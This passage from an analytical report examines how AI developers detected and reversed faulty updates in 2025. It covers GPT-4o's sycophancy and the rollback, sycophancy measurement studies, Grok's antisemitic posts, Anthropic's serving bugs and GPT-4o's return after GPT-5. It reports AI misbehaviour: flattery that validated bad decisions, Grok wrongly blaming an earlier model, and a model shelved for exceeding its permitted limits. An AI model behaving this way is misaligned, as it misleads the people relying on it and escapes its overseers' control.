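The rollback did not change the answers people had already read or undo any decisions they had based on them, such as quitting a job. Willison told Goldman that some people might make important decisions based on advice that was really meant to make them feel good.

The flattering replies may also have influenced answers given after the rollback. A chatbot receives the earlier messages in a conversation along with each new one, so the restored version may have continued the flattery in existing conversations. Memory could have had a similar effect, since ChatGPT stores the facts it saves about a user outside the weights. If the faulty version recorded that a man was about to launch a brilliant doorstop business, a later version could have used that note. OpenAI did not mention in its two statements any review of the memories saved during those days.

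Learning that the praise was empty can also do harm. One participant in Noshin and colleagues' study was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT was so enthusiastic about it. After learning that the chatbot tended to please people, the participant abandoned the project and no longer knew which judgments to trust. The project may have been a bad one, but the participant now had no honest assessment of it.

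### How many people received the update

OpenAI did not say in either statement how many people used the new version, but its figure of 500 million weekly users allows a rough estimate. The new version handled all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT for a little over three days, from some time on Friday until the rollback began on Monday night.

If each of the 500 million opened ChatGPT on only one day a week, with those days spread evenly, about 214 million (500 million × 3/7) would have used it in those three days. If everyone used it daily, all 500 million would have. The true number should lie between these two.

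Some of ChatGPT's weekly users did not receive the update, either because they chose another model or because ChatGPT switched them to a smaller one after they reached their GPT-4o limit. OpenAI's weekly figure may also count a person with two accounts twice. Developers may not have received the update either, since Neowin reported at launch that it was not yet available in the API, although The Decoder wrote that the "chatgpt-4o-latest" alias still pointed to ChatGPT's newest model. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out people who used the faulty version during the A/B test, the gradual rollout or the rollback. The update probably reached at least 150 million people and possibly more than twice as many.

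Most users would have asked about recipes, homework or emails, and at worst received undue praise. But OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. If only one user in a thousand asked for advice on a serious decision during those days, that would be 150,000 people at the low end of the estimate. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure the real one.

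### Counting from an earlier date

People were complaining about ChatGPT's flattery before the April rollout, so the fault may have lasted longer than the three-day lag suggests. On 18 April a user named Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met," a post that Entrepreneur reprinted. On 22 April Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about the chatbot's relentless cheerfulness, which she traced to the version OpenAI had released on 27 March. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable*, wrote that Altman's Sunday post followed weeks of complaints.

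Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people said it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few of his lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

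| Starting point | Date in 2025 | Days until 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes the April rollout | 25 April | 2 |
| OpenAI begins the April rollout | 24 April | 3 |
| Crouse reports complaints about the March version | 22 April | 5 |
| Weiss posts his complaint | 18 April | 9 |
| OpenAI releases the March version | 27 March | 31 |
| Altman receives the puzzling emails | March, exact day unknown | 27 to 57 |

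The three-day figure is a fair measure of how quickly OpenAI noticed that the April update had made the model worse, but it is much too short for the flattery as a whole. Altman's post blamed "the last couple of" updates, which include the March version. Counting from that version, OpenAI took a month to notice.

Members of OpenAI's model behavior team knew about ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users before either update came out. Crouse notes that in February they had told The Verge that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a people pleaser. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it could not tell when the tendency had become bad enough to withdraw a version. In April, public ridicule of the company took the place of a test.

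The emails are harder to interpret. Their senders described awe and a feeling of being understood, which differs from praise for a silly business idea, though a model that validates whatever it reads could produce both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say what the lieutenants found. The March version came out only on the 27th, so any email sent before then concerned an even older version, and going back to GG could not have removed whatever had prompted it.

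## What the April rollback restored, and whether the checks improved

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored at the end of April 2025 also flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified it as the late March version, which The Decoder, summarizing their report, wrote had "sycophancy issues of its own." The rollback removed only the latest of the updates that Altman had blamed for the flattery.

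*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI went back to the snapshot of 20 November 2024. This is probably a mistake. That snapshot was the newest dated GPT-4o model in the API, but OpenAI had updated the ChatGPT version in January and March, and it says it returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version." A return to the November snapshot would have removed the March update, which users were already complaining about, as well as the April one.

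OpenAI told users that the restored version behaved in a "more balanced" way. It was very likely more balanced than the version it replaced, but the company had no deployment test that could measure how balanced either version was.

### Choosing a version to go back to

The rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o, which had been through the same kinds of check as the April one. None of those checks measured sycophancy, so passing them was no evidence that the March version flattered users less. OpenAI had also run the March version for all its users for four weeks. That is good evidence about crashes and slow replies but poor evidence about flattery, because people who enjoy praise have no reason to report it.

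Engineers usually roll ordinary software back to the last version that worked. Sycophancy comes in degrees, so a model's previous version may also be sycophantic, but less so, and the developer has to decide how far back to go. A version older than the one OpenAI restored might have flattered users less, but returning to it would have undone months of other improvements and brought back older faults. OpenAI did not explain how it weighed this tradeoff, or whether it considered any version from before March.

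A simple test would have helped. Engineers could have given 2,000 Reddit posts like those in Cheng and colleagues' test to the November, January, March and April versions, for a total of 8,000 answers, a tiny load for ChatGPT. If one version took the poster's side in 45 percent of cases and another in 51 percent (hypothetical figures), the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so the engineers could be fairly sure the gap was real.

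The checks might have shown that every version did badly. Cheng and colleagues report that the 11 models in their study affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user's message mentioned manipulation or deception.

### Tests after the rollback

Journalists tried the restored version immediately. Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea "in a philosophical or metaphorical sense," then added that there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied, "Nah, you're not a god." ChatGPT's answer was more accommodating, but it was accurate. One question with an obvious answer can't show how a model handles a bad idea that sounds plausible.

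Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, ran his own sycophancy tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May 2025, he wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy," but asked what those tests would have shown. The article's full title, as listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, describes his results as "extremely weird" and says "we're a long way from making AI behave."

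His question is a serious one for anyone who thinks the only problem was a missing test. A test helps only if the developer can use its results to decide what to do. If a model flatters users in one set of questions and contradicts them for no reason in another, someone still has to decide whether it is fit to release.

### What OpenAI promised

On 2 May OpenAI set out how it would change its process. Four of its promises are specific enough to compare with later events:

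- It would formally treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as problems that can block a launch.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.
- It would "in some cases" run an opt-in alpha phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly.
- It would announce even subtle updates, and list the known limitations of each.

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results look good, because in April the testers' unease had counted for less than those results. Willison had read the company's account of its "vibe checks" as more evidence that "the entire AI industry runs on 'vibes'." The new rule would give testers' impressions more weight, which is reasonable when the testers know the product well and no better test exists yet.

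The promise reversed a recent trend at the company. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April before publishing the model's safety report. A day later, OpenAI published a new edition of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment.

The best-known case since then of OpenAI holding back a model over its behavior came in September 2026. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was permitted to do.

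That was a fault of behavior, so the decision fits the promise. But it was an easier decision than the one in April, because overstepping permissions in a test is a definite failure, whereas the April testers had only an impression to report. The decisive evidence of better checks would be OpenAI holding back a chatbot on its testers' judgment even though the A/B test favored it. Outsiders might never hear of such a case, since users wouldn't complain about a model that was never released.

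The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI over competition, and the company aimed to increase its daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

OpenAI did not have a finished test for sycophancy. Its head of model behavior said in a Reddit Q&A that the company was thinking about how to evaluate it in a more "'objective' and scalable way," Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported.

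The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August, compares the new model's sycophancy with that of the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also sampled answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

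OpenAI kept this promise for its next big launch, and the improvement looks large. But it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. Reporting such a score after training on one raises the same doubt as the thumbs-up ratings did in April, because the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects. The sample of real conversations is better evidence than the fixed messages, but it depends just as much on what the scorer can detect.

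The trend is also hard to follow over several years. OpenAI later published figures on how often problematic exchanges occur in ChatGPT. Georgetown Law objects that the company did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates, and warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones." If the measure changes whenever the model does, outsiders cannot tell whether a new version is worse than the last.

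OpenAI promised an alpha phase but gave no date, number of volunteers or rule for which updates would go through it, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise. It was still a good idea, because a few thousand volunteers trying silly business plans on the April update would probably have caught its sycophancy within a day or two. They would have been less likely to catch a model whose bad advice sounded sensible.

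After April 2025, OpenAI's release notes recorded even small edits to the system prompt, such as those made in May 2025 and January 2026.

Developers can use release notes to announce only the changes they intend, though, so users could not have learned from them that OpenAI had lowered the GPT-5.2 Thinking setting on the day it did so by mistake. The April sycophancy was also unintended, so OpenAI would not have listed it even if it had already been publishing known limitations that month.

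### One model, two products

OpenAI's figures need an outside check, and most researchers who attempt one use the API because software can send it thousands of questions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT app, because most people talk to the models in the app.

The team wrote 14 opening messages. Some raised conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs or weather control, some suggested psychosis or mania, and others began an amateur scientific theory. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. To test the app, research assistants pasted every message by hand into paid ChatGPT accounts. To test the API, the team sent the messages to the aliases OpenAI provides for reproducing ChatGPT's behavior. Testing two models through both the app and the API produced 56 conversations and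 1,120 replies.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject to something safer, and referring the person to outside help). They rated the strength of each behavior they found from 1 to 3. The research assistants agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviors, but the main results stayed the same whichever grader the team used.

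In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per reply as GPT-5. The researchers had no stake in the result, and their finding supports OpenAI's claim of a real improvement. However, GPT-5 showed only slightly more of the helpful behaviors, and the researchers conclude that it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. They also cite a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. They say the family's filings cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 as evidence that the company's testing for such behavior was badly inadequate.

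GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as it did in the app, and the app version referred people to outside help 40 times as often. The gap for GPT-5 was smaller and in the other direction, with somewhat worse behavior in the app. If GPT-5's score in the app is set to 1, GPT-4o scored about 3 in the app and nearly 6 through the API. A researcher who used only the API would therefore have concluded that OpenAI had cut harmful behavior by a factor of about six or more, when the reduction for people using the app was a factor of about three.

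Kirgis and colleagues assumed the weights were the same in both places, as OpenAI's documentation implies. In that case, the differences must come from what OpenAI adds in the app, such as the system prompt and moderation filters. The app results also come from the version of GPT-4o available to paying customers after GPT-5's launch, which may not be exactly the version OpenAI restored in April.

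When the team tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. OpenAI can change which model an alias points to, so a sycophancy score for an alias describes only the model behind it on the day of the test.

### Measuring many models

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), two economists at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 54 models from eight companies in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote 60 standard opening messages, each from someone leaning one way or the other on one of 30 decisions, and sent them to every model. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy in newer models.

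In *The Age of AI Flattery*, the researcher David Rozado pushed back against models' answers and counted how often their replies flattered him. Some models flattered him about 10 percent of the time and others more than half the time. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet tended to do so more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both findings can be correct, because Conlon and Schwardmann analyzed first replies, while Rozado analyzed how models respond after an objection, which is when Yao and colleagues had also found them most likely to give way. Syco-bench, a public benchmark, has four sycophancy tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, rates an idea higher when the user says it is theirs, and plays along with delusions. Models differ a great deal on each test, but a model's result on one only weakly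 predicts its results on the others. A company could therefore truthfully report that a new version is less sycophantic on one test even if it is more sycophantic on another.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether sycophancy changes what people do, and their results are the most reassuring in this literature. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot first, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82 percent expected the reverse.

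The economists suggest that the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. The chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic lost most of this benefit, but still left people no further apart than deciding alone did. The tasks were short and well defined, and the stakes were small. Someone who asks whether to stop taking medication brings far more emotion to the conversation and may return to it for weeks, so the result doesn't show that the April update was harmless.

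Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic AI, and four OpenAI employees recalled that the flattering version of GPT-4o brought users back. These findings could be consistent if people like some agreement but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that ordinary chatbots may already be close to the preferred amount. People may also want validation about a quarrel with a friend more than about an investment, which could explain the difference too.

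The timing of feedback may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann asked for ratings after people had made their decision, whereas a thumbs-up usually follows a single reply. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in its use of feedback, and these results give some support to asking later.

### How a lower score can hide a stubborn model

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a museum is open on Mondays, and the user replies that the notice on the door says it is closed. A good model would change its answer, but a model trained never to give in to users would insist that the museum is open, and that habit would raise its score on many sycophancy tests.

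Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is closely connected to in-context updating, their term for a model revising its answer in light of information it meets during a conversation. They regard sycophancy about facts as a case of this in which the model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported assertion.

Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. To questions a model could answer correctly, they added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied who it was attributed to. The models followed the user's claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than either. When the user and a credible source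 backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually chose the source's. Models were also more likely to accept a source's claim when told that the source had been right more often in the past.

In another experiment, researchers told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made almost no difference to how much the models agreed, though it should have made them agree less if they were doing so to please the user.

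Next, the researchers measured how readily each model accepted the same claim from the user and from a source described as reliable. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was correct, so changing its answer would have improved the result.

| Model | Accepts the user's claim | Accepts a reliable source's claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
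| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

On the first column alone, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored the reliable source nearly three times out of four. Sonnet 5 followed the source almost every time, but it accepted far too much from the user. An ideal model would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, and neither model comes close. Among the open models in the study, too, those that deferred less to users learned less from anyone else.

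Models differ in confidence, and a confident model might resist every claim for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, so the researchers also compared each model with itself before and after simple remedies. They gave every model system prompts warning against deferring to the user, and for the open models they also tried adjusting internal activity directly. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. This decline was closely linked to the decline in deference to the user, with a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

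Researchers found a very small set of weights in open models that supports sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became much less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Some of the same weights seem to support both behaviors, so a developer who trains against sycophancy may unintentionally make a model less willing to accept valid corrections.

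The experiments concern facts, while the April update's worst problem was its praise for people and their plans. Calling a bad business idea "genius" is not useful, so OpenAI could probably cut such praise without losing much. The trade-off applies when a user states something about their own life, health or work that the model cannot check. The user is sometimes wrong but is often the best source available. A release test that counts only how often a model gives way would reward it for disbelieving users whether or not they are right, so Shapira, Cheng and Orgad recommend measuring warranted updating alongside sycophancy.

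## Faults that xAI and Anthropic reversed between July and September 2025

The April fault was in GPT-4o's weights, and OpenAI fixed it by restoring older ones. Over the next five months, xAI and Anthropic reversed faults that were not in their models' weights. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after a change to its instructions. In August and September, bugs in the software that ran Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse.

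### Grok on X, July 2025

Grok replies publicly when a user of X, which xAI owns, types "@grok" in a post. On 8 July the account began posting antisemitic stereotypes and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprovoked. xAI apologized late on 11 July in a thread on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the thread at length, and a web page titled *Groks instructies* reproduces it.

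xAI says it updated software "upstream" of the @grok account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update reactivated outdated code, which added old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. The language model did not change, and xAI says the fault affected none of its other services that used a Grok model.

xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether the fault goes away, and blamed three lines of Grok's instructions. One was to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler, but xAI concluded that they made Grok reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

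Musk's explanation on 9 July was that Grok had been "too eager to please." This resembles sycophancy, although Grok echoed strangers' hatred rather than praising their business plans, as GPT-4o had. OpenAI had ruled out a similar tone-matching instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt as the cause of the April flattery. The harm such an instruction does probably depends on the model, its other instructions and the tone it is matching.

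xAI's update to Grok was live for 16 hours. The company saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. It attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage." NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading the chatbot into worse posts.

xAI did not say who first noticed. Its staff monitor the account, but complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, came before xAI announced that it was removing posts, according to Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*. Grok itself was no help in explaining the fault. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, around when xAI disabled it, it blamed "an earlier model iteration," as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false,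 offensive things on X*. xAI later said that the model was not the cause.

### When the Grok fault began

The 16-hour figure is right only if the old instructions were the only cause, but xAI had made another change a few days earlier. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly." Over that weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR traces the fault to this line, which xAI removed on Tuesday 8 July.

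*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published in Fortune that Tuesday morning, reported complaints that Grok's politics had shifted. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, blamed the new system prompt, which he said was introduced on Monday. The Daily Dot wrote that users had found strange Grok posts going back to 5 July. Counting from then, xAI took about three days to recognize the fault, the same as OpenAI in April.

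Both changes may have contributed, with the published line tilting Grok's politics and the old instructions pushing it much further. The most extreme reported posts date from 8 July, after the late-night update, which supports xAI's account. xAI also seems not to have thought the published line dangerous in itself, since its next model, Grok 4, was again allowed to make politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. But xAI had an interest in blaming the old instructions, because leftover code is less embarrassing than an instruction the company wrote on purpose that week.

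Outsiders could not check xAI's account against the system prompts it published. xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts, after what it called an "unauthorized modification" made Grok bring up false claims about South Africa in unrelated conversations. Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the published history. This is consistent with xAI's account, because the outdated code would have added the line after the published prompt. Anyone who read the public prompt on 8 July therefore saw only the weekend's change. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged it to automate this.

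### How xAI reversed the fault

xAI deleted the old instructions and rewrote the system around them. It then tested the result by simulating the posts and threads that had provoked the bad replies. This was not quite a rollback, because the system that returned differed from the one in use before 7 July. xAI had also released Grok 4 on 9 July, as it had planned before the incident, so any improvement may have come partly from a new model.

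The company also removed many of the posts, but screenshots and jokes about them remained online. Within a week, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it was searching the web and finding the viral Nazi-themed name that Grok had used on 8 July. xAI changed the prompt again, and Willison (2025) quotes a new line telling the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

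The July fault was at least the third in Grok's instructions that year. In February, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it and that the company reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Hickenlooper's Senate office, asks what those checks were and whether xAI followed a different process in July.

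A review of prompt edits could easily miss text that other software adds later. xAI says it tests a new language model first on its own and then connected to @grok, with many kinds of simulated users. It did not say whether the 7 July update, which involved no new model, went through those tests.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults were much harder to see. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explains that three separate bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse. All three were in the systems that serve the model, or run it for users. Their tasks include sending each request to a suitable machine, doing the calculations and choosing each word of the answer. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and through its own platform and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, so a change that works in one place can fail in another.

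| Bug | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

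The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers misrouted many more, and the share of requests misrouted peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

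The second bug came from a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer.

The third fault affected how a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). The model calculates a probability for every possible token, then picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.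 The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Two of the three bugs involved techniques for running the model faster, which can degrade a model by accident even if the company never does so deliberately.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs

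Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials of new software on a small "canary" group before wider release did not isolate the problem. Anthropic says its evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, and that the company relied too much on noisy tests.

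In a hypothetical example, Claude normally answers 80 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60 percent when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 points. Nobody would notice this on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. The test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice as large as the noise. If 16 percent of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which the 1,000-question test has a fair chance of detecting.

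Even the larger test would miss such faults if it didn't run on the servers that customers use. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

The complaints were confusing because the bad answers were unevenly spread. Once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up messages too, so one Claude user could get repeated bad answers while another saw nothing unusual. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. Its privacy rules also made the bugs harder to reproduce, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

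Anthropic's postmortem dates the start of its investigation to late August. In a notice posted to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), just after midnight UTC on 9 September, the company said it had opened an incident "last week." It listed two bugs, said both were resolved and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped to isolate them. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. The corrected routing reached all of Anthropic's own platform on 16 September and Amazon's on 18 September, so some customers could still have received misrouted answers after the company had told them the problem was resolved.

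### Comparing the three cases

Both times in this table run from the start of the release that caused the fault. Where Anthropic did not say when it recognized a bug, the date of the first fix gives an upper limit on the time to recognition.

| Case | What changed | Time to recognition | Time to reversal | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Weights | 3 days | 5 days | New system prompt, then rollback to earlier weights |
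| Grok, July | Instructions, through a software update | Less than 13 hours | 16 hours | Account disabled, then instructions deleted |
| Claude, wrong servers | Routing of requests | 30 days at most | 30 days to the first fix, 44 to the last platform | Corrected software |
| Claude, corrupted output | Server configuration | 8 days at most | 8 days | Rollback of the configuration |
| Claude, faulty choice of words | Code for choosing tokens | 10 days at most | Up to 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Rollback of the code, then a more exact method |

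Three cases are too few to show how often updates go wrong, how long a typical fault lasts, or how the companies rank. They are also a biased sample, because they include only faults that people noticed and the companies chose to explain.

These cases suggest why some faults last longer than others. A single antisemitic post from Grok was enough to show that something was wrong, and anyone on X could see and share it. GPT-4o's flattery affected far more conversations, but they were private and many users enjoyed being flattered. A mistake in code that Claude writes is weak evidence of a fault, because Claude also makes mistakes when it is working properly. A user would have to compare many answers to suspect a change.

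Anthropic's routing bug is the best evidence that faults affecting more requests are fixed sooner. The bug went unfixed for 24 days while it affected a small share of requests. A change on 29 August made it much more common, and Anthropic deployed a fix within six days. Two other bugs had begun that week and added to the complaints, so the larger share may not fully explain the faster fix.

How a company can reverse a fault depends on where the fault is. A developer can delete a bad instruction as soon as it knows which line is bad. On 8 July xAI did not yet know which line was at fault, so it turned off Grok's account on X while it searched. That was reasonable for one account on a social network, but would have been much harder for ChatGPT's default model, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's fault was in the model's weights, which have no single bad line to delete, so it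 had to replace all of them.

Developers can often return serving software to an earlier version, as Anthropic did for two of Claude's three bugs. For the third, Anthropic had to correct the routing of requests. Undoing the change of 29 August would probably have reduced the number of misrouted requests, but the bug was more than three weeks older than that change. Restoring older weights would not have fixed any of the three bugs, because nothing was wrong with the weights.

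The first step is therefore to find the faulty part, and comparing products that run the same model helps. If xAI's other services behaved normally, the problem was probably in what xAI had added for X. The second and third Claude bugs did not affect Amazon's or Google's platforms, which pointed to Anthropic's own servers. Customers with access to more than one platform can make the same comparison. Others have little protection, because requesting a dated snapshot keeps the weights the same but not the serving software.

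## GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o and GPT-4o returns, August 2025

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Protests followed, made stronger by a fault in the launch, and a day later Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back.

### The launch on 7 August

GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a group of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for hard ones, and a router, software that picks between them for each question. The router considers the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, any tools the answer needs, and what the user asks for, so typing "think hard about this" should bring in the reasoning model. The man with the doorstops would probably get the fast model if he asked for a shop name, and should get the reasoning model if he asked how long his savings would last at three different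 levels of sales. OpenAI keeps training the router on several signals, including when users switch models by hand.

The router was meant to replace a long menu of models, which Altman had called a "very confusing mess" at a press briefing (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Many people had stayed with GPT-4o, the default, and never tried the stronger models (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI listed eight models for retirement, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Users kept their old conversations, but ChatGPT continued each one with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

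Consumer accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no notice period. In April, by contrast, OpenAI had given 20 days' notice before retiring GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, from the app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 August did give 30 days' notice that an older voice mode would be retired. In September OpenAI postponed that retirement because some users said the old voice was special to them.

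### From the first protests to the restored menu

On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. The loss of GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Altman replied around noon California time that OpenAI would bring the model back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it." In a post on X the same day, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he conceded that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for."

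GPT-4o reappeared over the weekend, but Plus subscribers had to turn on a setting called "show legacy models" to find it, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On Tuesday 12 August OpenAI put it back in the default menu for all paying users. A second setting, "Show additional models," added o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Altman, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o, but did not say how many days.

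GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT only for paying users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. SiliconANGLE put the number of paying subscribers at about 5 million, out of roughly 700 million weekly users. Even if the true number was five times as high, more than 96 percent of users lacked access to GPT-4o. In the April rollback, free users had received the restored version before paying users.

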